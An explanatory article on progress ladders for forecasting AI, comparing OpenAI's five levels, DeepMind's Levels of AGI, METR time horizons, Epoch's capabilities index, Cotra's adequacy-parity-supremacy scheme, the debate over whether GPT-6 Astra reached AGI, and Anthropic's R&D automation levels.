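# Progress ladders as a tool for forecasting AI

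## What a progress ladder is and what it claims

A progress ladder is an ordered set of named levels that its makers expect artificial intelligence (AI), or people's use of AI, to pass through. Forecasters use ladders to say where AI stands now, what comes next and, in the more ambitious cases, when. The car industry already had a similar scale, on which engineers grade self-driving vehicles from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5.

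OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has one of the best-known ladders. It became public on July 11, 2024, through Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, a report on five levels that OpenAI had shown its staff at an all-hands meeting that week. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) passed on the short definitions from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced. Between them the two accounts give this list:

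1. Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level. The fuller description is basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions, for as long as several days, on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of a whole organization.

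OpenAI said the levels were for tracking its progress toward software that outperforms humans, and it planned to show them to investors and others outside the company. Executives and other senior leaders drew up the list, called it a work in progress, and expected to adjust it after hearing from employees, investors and the board. They told staff they thought the company was on Level 1, close to Level 2. Bloomberg reported no tests or dates for reaching any level. The wording was also loose, since Bloomberg's own text describes Level 4 as AI that comes up with new innovations, which is much more than aiding in invention.

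The list is also supposed to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject of OpenAI's stated mission, which the company defines as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the term appears in none of the five levels, so a reader cannot tell whether AGI arrives at Level 4, at Level 5 or at a later level not on the list. The omission was awkward because, under OpenAI's structure at the time, Microsoft's licenses covered only technology that came before AGI, and the board was to decide when the company had attained it.

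### Google DeepMind's grid

Eight months earlier, researchers at Google's AI laboratory had published a more carefully specified ladder. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well, and is rated as either narrow or general.

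| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowdwork such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none when the paper appeared |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
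| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

Each system is compared only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A Competent general system, for example, has to at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some.

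Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as two-valued and propose five levels instead, based on how many tasks a system has mastered. The objection seems fair, since the grid has only two categories to cover the wide range between a protein-folding program and a system that can do most of what people do with their minds.

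Morris and colleagues use a separate six-level scale for autonomy, meaning how much the system does without a human. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 5 AI serves as a tool, a consultant that acts only when called on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads with human guidance, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not require them, and designers and users may prefer a lower level for safety, teaching or enjoyment. Axios reported that neither company's levels referred to autonomous AI. This was wrong about DeepMind's, though the mistake is easy to make from the main table alone.

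*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival ways to settle whether something is AGI, rates the DeepMind ladder highly for stating exactly what part autonomy plays. It rates the ladder lower on revision, because the ladder has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or choice of tests.

### Capability, autonomy and adoption

A capability ladder describes what a system can do, and an autonomy ladder describes how much it does without a human. DeepMind's performance levels, from Emerging to Superhuman, are a capability ladder. Its scale from tool to agent is an autonomy ladder, as are the self-driving levels.

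The levels of an adoption ladder describe how far people or organizations have put a technology to use. Clean examples are scarcer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organization RAND, comes nearest, with three levels: demonstrating a capability, deploying it, and transforming society. It isn't a clean example because only the upper two levels concern use.

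OpenAI's list mixes capabilities with levels of autonomy. Chatbots, Reasoners and Innovators are capabilities. Agents is mostly a level of autonomy, since its distinguishing feature is that the system acts for days on someone's behalf. Organizations could refer to a capability, meaning that a system is able to do an organization's work, or to adoption, meaning that organizations actually run on such systems. The published wording favors the capability reading, but a forecaster who doesn't notice the difference can wait for the wrong event.

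### Levels and numbers

All of these ladders are ordinal scales, which give the order of their levels but not the distance between them. Renumbering OpenAI's levels 1, 2, 10, 11 and 500 would lose no information. One therefore cannot average levels, call Level 4 twice as advanced as Level 2, or infer that the next level will take two years because the last one did. DeepMind's percentiles don't supply distances either, because a percentile is a rank among people. It measures how many skilled adults a system beats, not how much harder it is to build a system that beats 99 in 100 than one that beats 90. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level faster. Five levels also yield at most four waiting times, which is very little data for fitting a trend.

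The alternative is a continuous measure, a quantity that forecasters can plot over time and extrapolate. Two such measures matter most for AI forecasting.

One is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR, an organization that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, the researchers timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

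$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly at the skills AI research calls for, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

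METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can run by itself. People often misread it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. A two-hour task in this set is closer to what a new hire could finish in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could.

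The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, builds it by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale of general capability. The formula has the same form as METR's. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the whole table of results. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI sets the units by convention, assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, a later model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the same method to make simple forecasts and look for sudden accelerations.

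When a forecast is a number, its error can be measured. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The leading model then stood at about five hours. By March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, since the tests contained few very long tasks and the best models could already do nearly all the tasks. A forecast of the form "Level 3 by December" can't be checked against interim results in this way, because it stays unresolved until the level is reached.

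Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, doubts that any current measure of AI has equal intervals, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. The Epoch index spaces models by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve would space them differently. Lewis sees a similar problem with time horizons. If every extra hour stood for an equal gain in ability, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months later, would be larger than all the gains AI had made before it.

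Taking logarithms, so that equal multiples count as equal steps, does not fully solve this problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

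Ladders and continuous measures are therefore more alike than they first appear. Both give a more reliable order than distance. Continuous measures have the advantage of supplying many data points, and the slope of the trend through those points is fairly robust to changes in the analysis. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues had also trusted their slope more than any single model's value.

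A value on the capabilities index is, by Epoch AI's own account, "an abstract number" until someone converts it back into benchmark scores. Nobody knows offhand how a model scoring 160 would affect the market for accountants. Readers can at least picture a level called Organizations, which is much of why ladders persist alongside better measurements.

### Five claims in one

A forecaster who relies on a ladder takes on five separate claims:

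1. The levels are recognizable, so that people can agree on whether something meets the stated condition.
2. One can place a given system on a single level.
3. AI reaches the levels in the order listed.
4. One can estimate the time to the next level.
5. Reaching a level matters for the world.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and people often mistake an argument against one for an argument against ladders in general.

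A rung on a progress ladder can be hard to recognize even if it is important and in the right order. OpenAI's Reasoners may be an example. Axios suspected that AI companies were only replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI. If so, Reasoners could still come after Chatbots and before Agents, and their arrival could still be important, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had arrived. OpenAI's leaders could still place their own systems on the ladder by their own judgment, as they did in July 2024.

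DeepMind's ladder has nearly the opposite problem. It is clear whether a system beats half of skilled adults on any one task, but hard to combine results across tasks into a single level. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, and Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They left open what share of tasks a system must pass to earn a level, though they expected it to be very high and probably less than 100 percent.

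*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor that shares three authors with the earlier paper, replaces the single level with a profile. It proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting how the system ranks among people on each. A system above the median person on all ten would come close to the old Competent level, though the standard is lower because the comparison is now with adults who finished secondary school rather than with skilled practitioners.

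The order of the levels on DeepMind's ladder is secure, because anything that beats 90 percent of people at a task also beats 50 percent of them. OpenAI's levels have no such guarantee. An AI could in principle aid in invention without being able to act alone for days, and Goldman raised the possibility of skipping a level or two as soon as the list came out. A ladder in the wrong order is still usable as a checklist, because each level can be recognizable and can matter when it is reached.

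A guaranteed order, however, does not help predict when each level will be reached. DeepMind's ladder is the better ordered of the two, and it includes no dates. Forecasting a date requires something from outside the ladder, usually a continuous measure and an assumption about which value of it corresponds to the level.

The remaining claim is that reaching a level matters. Morris and colleagues deliberately define their levels by what a system could do, regardless of whether anyone uses it. They estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 performed at Expert level but may have been only Competent in practice, because most people could not write good enough prompts. The gap between ability and use could be far wider across a whole economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to change a society, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.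 AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between ability and full use. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later, in 2116, though both dates now look late.

### What people want from ladders

The most modest use of a ladder is as a common vocabulary. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would help discussions of AI as the driving levels had helped discussions of autonomous cars. They illustrate this by sorting other people's definitions of AGI into their own grid. The view that the language models of 2023 already were AGI corresponds to the Emerging level. OpenAI's definition, which stresses outperforming humans at most valuable work, fits Virtuoso better. Two people who hold these views may argue over whether AGI has arrived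 without disagreeing about any fact. But a common vocabulary will not settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people who share definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions about timing.

Forecasters also want questions that resolve soon. "When will AGI arrive?" may go unanswered for years, and meanwhile nobody learns which forecasters deserve attention. Sarma and colleagues consider the shortage of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses and suggest, among other remedies, running forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. The levels of a ladder are natural candidates for these milestones.

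Governments and companies hope for warning before they have to make decisions. To provide it, Morris and colleagues intended to pair each level with the risks it introduces, such as large-scale job displacement at Expert and the most extreme dangers at Virtuoso and above. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable signs that would force planners to revisit their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Some AI developers already tie safety measures to levels like these.

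These uses depend on the five claims to very different degrees. A shared vocabulary needs levels that people can recognize and rough agreement about where systems stand. A forecasting tournament question needs a condition clear enough for a judge to rule on, but it can be resolved even if the levels don't come in order. Warning depends on nearly all the claims, because observers must be able to identify the warning level, it must come before the danger, and the interval between them must be long enough for someone to act.

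## How levels are defined, and where definitions fail

A level's definition must specify at least five things for people to agree on whether a system has reached it: which tasks count, which humans the system must match, how reliably it must succeed, how much money and which tools it may use, and who judges. Most published definitions specify one or two of these.

### What two well-known levels leave open

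OpenAI's second level, Reasoners, requires an AI to solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. Nobody has listed the basic problems. The doctorate could be in any field, although a chemist and a historian will each do better on easy problems in their own field. The person gets no tools, but it is unclear whether the AI may search the web or run code. OpenAI set no required success rate, and its own leaders judged whether the level had been reached.

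Google DeepMind's Competent level compares AI with the median skilled adult, which is a much clearer standard, but it has no fixed list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the ladder only a middling rating for testability, because Google DeepMind described what a future set of tests should look like but did not supply one that anyone could run.

A percentile also doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, reports results from a test in which the model had to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. If a level required 95 percent, Astra would miss it with one attempt allowed and reach it with four.

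Even when a definition specifies precisely whom AI is compared with, changing the range of tasks can reverse the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. If "many tasks" is enough, the claim may hold. A proposal by 33 researchers also compares AI with a well-educated adult, but requires AI to match that adult across ten broad abilities. The systems it examined in 2025 failed, mainly because they were very poor at storing long-term memories.

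The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that defined AGI in unusual detail for its expert panel, LEAP. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor. For the forecast, AGI exists when more than half the panel agrees that it does.

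| | Reasoners (OpenAI) | Competent, general (DeepMind) | AGI (LEAP panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "basic" problems, no list | most cognitive tasks, no list | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Humans | holder of a doctorate, field open | median skilled adult | 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 |
| Reliability | open | open | open |
| Cost and tools | human has no tools; cost and AI's tools open | open | at most 5 times the cost of human labor; tools open |
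| Judge | OpenAI's leaders | open | majority of the panel |

The panel's numbers are arbitrary, and someone could fairly ask why the limit is five times the cost of labor and not twice. But an explicit threshold, even an arbitrary one, is more useful for forecasting than a sensible one that people interpret differently.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra gets around the list of tasks altogether. In a 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three levels by how much output a sector would lose if all its humans disappeared, or all its AIs:

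- **Adequacy** is the first time that removing the humans costs less than 100 percent of output. The machines can keep going alone, however badly.
- **Parity** is the first time that removing the AIs costs more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the humans would raise output.

In symbols, let *Y* be output when humans and AIs work together, *Y*<sub>A</sub> what the AIs would produce alone, and *Y*<sub>H</sub> what the humans would produce alone. The two losses are

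$$L_{\text{no humans}} = 1 - \frac{Y_A}{Y}, \qquad L_{\text{no AIs}} = 1 - \frac{Y_H}{Y}$$

Adequacy means the loss without humans is below 1, and supremacy means it is below 0. Parity means the loss without AIs is greater than the loss without humans, or equivalently, that the AIs alone would produce more than the humans alone.

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of research progress a month. The invented figures below describe the company as its AIs improve, with joint output reset to 100 each time.

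| AIs alone | Humans alone | Loss without humans | Loss without AIs | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100% | 30% | none |
| 5 | 50 | 95% | 50% | adequacy |
| 40 | 25 | 60% | 75% | parity |
| 80 | 10 | 20% | 90% | parity |
| 110 | 5 | −10% | 95% | supremacy |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100 percent, because humans and machines make each other more productive. In the parity row with 40 units, they add up to 135. Cotra gives farming as an example of a sector that has not even reached adequacy. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent, but without people they would fall by 100 percent, because machines such as combine harvesters still need people to operate them. At parity, humans may still be better than AIs at many important parts of the work. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as a loss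 of less than 25 percent when the leading company fires all its technical staff. That corresponds to the row with 80 units, somewhat beyond parity.

Cotra applies the three levels to two sectors, AI research and AI production, giving six milestones. AI production covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Cotra expects these two sectors to set the pace for every other sector. Supremacy in AI production would require such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that, in Cotra's view, humans would by then be worse than useless at any physical goal whose achievement an outsider could verify.

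This is a clever way to define a level. It needs no separate threshold for reliability, because unreliable work shows up as lost output. It also accounts for cost, at least at the top of the ladder, where humans are no longer worth the overhead. And nobody has to decide whether a research company's work consists of 50 tasks or 5,000.

No practical test would settle whether AI research has reached adequacy. No company will send all its researchers home to see what happens, and Cotra admits that adequacy may therefore pass unnoticed, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could only just manage it. Cotra guessed that AI agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra would not have been very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might push the field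 forward a little over years.

That guess also points to a gap in the definition, which doesn't specify how long the AIs get. A team that achieves nothing in a month but something in five years is adequate only if it is given the longer period. Parity should be easier to notice, since an outage of AI tools gives at least a glimpse of what would be lost without AIs. Even then, a company that had years to reorganize around the loss would suffer less than one that lost its tools overnight.

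### How far the wording moves a date

Cotra thinks that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, shows a far larger effect between two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (median 2047) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (median 2116) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

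Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the delay between inventing a technology and using it, and describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording doesn't support this explanation, because machines that "could be built" need not be in use anywhere. Read literally, the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone, since an occupation is made up of tasks and an AI that can do every task can do all of those. The respondents may have pictured something different when they read "occupation" than when they read "task", or they may have assumed that deployment was required. Either way, the answers can't both be good forecasts of what the questions literally asked.

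The form of the question also affects estimates. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which a milestone had a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, this kind of framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For comparison, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Confusing the two milestones would produce an error more than five times as large as that 13-year shift.

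The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey gave a median of 2050 for AGI as the LEAP panel defined it. The panel's question left out physical work and set a higher human standard, and the respondents were different people, so the result isn't evidence that experts have become more cautious since 2023. The date also assumes that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance.

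### Flukes, tricks and moved goalposts

Many milestones have the form "an AI does X for the first time". Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the period when GPT-4 was the leading model, explains why these go wrong. The milestone of the first book written by an AI was met in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, by a program called Racter, came out. Racter was simple, special-purpose software with none of the abilities that people expect of an author, and the book attracted what interest it did because a computer had written it. As early as the 1960s, programs "passed" the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, mostly because the judges were unqualified.

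An AI can also achieve a first through a real ability that is narrower than people assumed. GPT-4 passed the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that practicing law requires. Second Thoughts therefore recommends milestones based on real work, such as the share of open requests for improvements to public software that an AI can handle. This measure fails because, as AI improves, it will handle every request it can and leave open only those it can't, so its score will stay near zero however good it becomes. One workaround is to count the closed requests that AI handled without human help, though this measures all the AI tools in use together and only after the fact.

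A simpler way to guard against flukes is to require several successes in different fields, and to exclude any that rely on a specialized program or that people value only because an AI produced them. AI has now met that standard for new mathematical and scientific results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof that a forced version of the equations of fluid flow can break down, a proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups, and faster methods for multiplying matrices.

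OpenAI's fourth level, Innovators, has a much lower threshold. According to OpenAI, Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. A single result like this is enough if Level 4 means AI that can "aid in invention", but if the AI has to come up with the innovation itself, we would need to know which ideas were Astra's.

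When a system passes a test and people then decide the test was poor, enthusiasts complain of moved goalposts. Second Thoughts describes the usual cycle: someone proposes a test that seems to need intelligence, a program passes it, and everyone sees how the program works and concludes that the test never needed intelligence. The complaint is fair when people change a standard only because they dislike the result. But people were right to decide that chess was a bad test of general reasoning, because a chess program can win by searching through moves and can do nothing else. Under the old definition, AI would have reached human-level reasoning in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion.

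How someone revises a level's definition matters more than whether they revise it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls for revisions that leave a record, keep older results interpretable, and apply to future systems and not to results already known. By that standard, a forecaster may improve the definition of Level 3 next year but must still score this year's forecast against the old definition.

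### Above the human range

DeepMind's ladder defines levels by human percentiles, so it can't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A system slightly better than the best human at everything and one a thousand times better would both be rated Superhuman. This matters if AI keeps improving after it passes people. Genewein and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, think human-level AI may bring a series of transformations instead of a single step.

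Genewein and colleagues suggest comparing superintelligence with large organizations of humans. This raises the upper limit of the scale, but organizations are a vaguer standard than individual people, because they differ more from one another and nobody has ranked them by how well they think. Genewein and colleagues also place AI on a continuum that ends in Universal AI, a theoretical ideal of intelligence. The continuum shows which direction counts as progress, but not where one level should end and the next begin.

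Cotra's definition of supremacy can be applied to more capable AIs because it doesn't need a human who is nearly as good as the machine. In chess, a computer alone now wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, because the human can do no better than agree with every move. But supremacy is the top level of Cotra's ladder. Once people contribute nothing, the effect of removing them measures how much they hindered the AIs, and it can stay the same while the AIs become far more capable.

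One can still compare AI systems by testing them against each other, as when chess programs play one another, or by measuring physical results such as energy generated or ore mined. Either method would support recognizable levels, though these would be named points on a continuous measure.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra reached AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", but the reporters understood the announcement differently. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, while Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI.

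Brockman's recorded words are more careful than most of the headlines. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and reports his view that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in one big moment. On whether Astra marked its arrival, he said "I think it might be about this model", as quoted by Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He made his most definite statement, "I think we're there", while inviting readers to decide for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took that quote from the Washington Post.

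A reporter also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, a reference to the old agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from a New Stack report and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI does not claim AGI in the main text of its launch post. On this evidence, Horne was right and Franzen was wrong, because OpenAI's president expressed a personal belief that AGI had arrived but the company did not declare it.

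The coverage also gave three different definitions of what OpenAI means by AGI, and a system could meet any one of them without meeting the other two. Franzen quoted the company's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini recalled a definition that covered all such work but only required systems to do it as well as humans. Constantin defined the term as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

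The same argument had come up at the start of 2026, when Cotra, in a post for Planned Obsolescence, disputed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was basically AGI. Cotra countered that it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. Cotra wrote that phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" are open to wildly different readings, and proposed asking instead when AI could survive and keep copying itself if every human died. Cotra conceded that even this milestone would probably have an ambiguous period, when a few humans were still working and nobody was sure whether they were needed.

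*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a more systematic way to examine such a claim. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Could competent people agree on the outcome of a test?
2. Does the definition require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
3. Does it make clear what part autonomy plays?
4. Is the standard of comparison precise?
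5. Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may revise it. The ratings are the author's judgment alone, and they concern how well a definition settles public disputes. According to the paper, forecasters would have reason to favor definitions tied to measurable trends.

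The paper rates OpenAI's charter definition "partial" on all five criteria. Testing whether AI outperforms humans at most valuable work is possible in principle, but it would take an enormous amount of measurement, and the definition doesn't specify the quality, supervision, cost or time involved. The reason for the partial rating on autonomy is less convincing. The paper treats the charter's position on autonomy as unstated, but the definition begins with "highly autonomous". The difficulty is that nobody has specified how much autonomy that requires.

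OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the charter's definition. It reported 41.4 percent on a test of automating work, 59.3 percent on a demanding exam for AI agents and 40.9 percent on its own data science tasks, with no human scores alongside them. A skilled person might do worse on these hard tests, but without human scores the results can't show that Astra outperforms anyone. OpenAI has a benchmark of economically valuable work, called GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out. The charter also does not exclude physical work. Astra works through a computer, so if nursing, building and cooking count, it is far from meeting the definition.

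ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar things, uses a very different definition. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this approach high on testability, breadth and standard of comparison. It gives partial ratings for autonomy and for stability, the latter because a score on one version of the test isn't comparable with a score on the next.

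The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. In a run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

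Whether Astra passed depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, its best score was 99.9 percent. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) gives both sides of the resulting argument. Critics call the extra software "scaffolding". Defenders answer that people use notebooks and calculators too, and nobody takes these away before deciding whether a person is intelligent.

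"As efficiently" can also be read in more than one way. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but its run cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid human participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted. To match that cost per game, the run would have had to cover more than 1,300 games, far more than the test contains.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. This is consistent with its statement when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are closed and predictable, so success at them is only weak evidence that a system can acquire "any skill a human can." ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, but Astra fell well short of doing so.

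So Astra had not been shown to meet either definition. Brockman's phrase about an era is even harder to test because, as Bauschard rightly says, it is a claim about history that people can only judge in retrospect. If a forecasting tournament had asked whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, its judge would have had to choose between Franzen's account of the briefing and Horne's. A question about whether any model would score 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 that year would have had a clear answer, as long as it named the harness.

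## How a system is placed on a level

Even when a level is clearly defined, it is hard to decide whether an AI system belongs on it, because AI systems do some things very well and others badly. Someone has to choose the tasks, rate the system on each one, combine the ratings into a single level, and check that other people would give the same ratings. The rule for combining the ratings is called a placement rule.

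Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the fullest current example, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measurements of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

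### The task list and the levels

The levels come from Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) begins by describing a weakness in AI forecasting. People extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or time horizons, although they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research. With a list of everything the research involves, they could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't.

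Economists already have a list like this for the whole American economy, called O\*NET. It describes about 1,000 jobs and their tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is far too broad. The first task listed is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's researchers collected over sixty narrower tasks from earlier studies and their own brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, Run, covers watching training runs and catching problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service stable for users. The researchers split a task if AI might automate two parts of it at very different times. They also made finer divisions where the work calls for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training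 recipe, because people seem to disagree about how soon AI will manage that.

They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. Anthropic's index uses the same scale, with the levels labeled AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | nothing of value | everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | the same work in the same way as before |
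| AL2 | Assists | speeds up or improves parts of the task | mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | large chunks, under close direction | makes the decisions and stitches the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | most of the task, from a high-level request | supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | the whole task | little or nothing |

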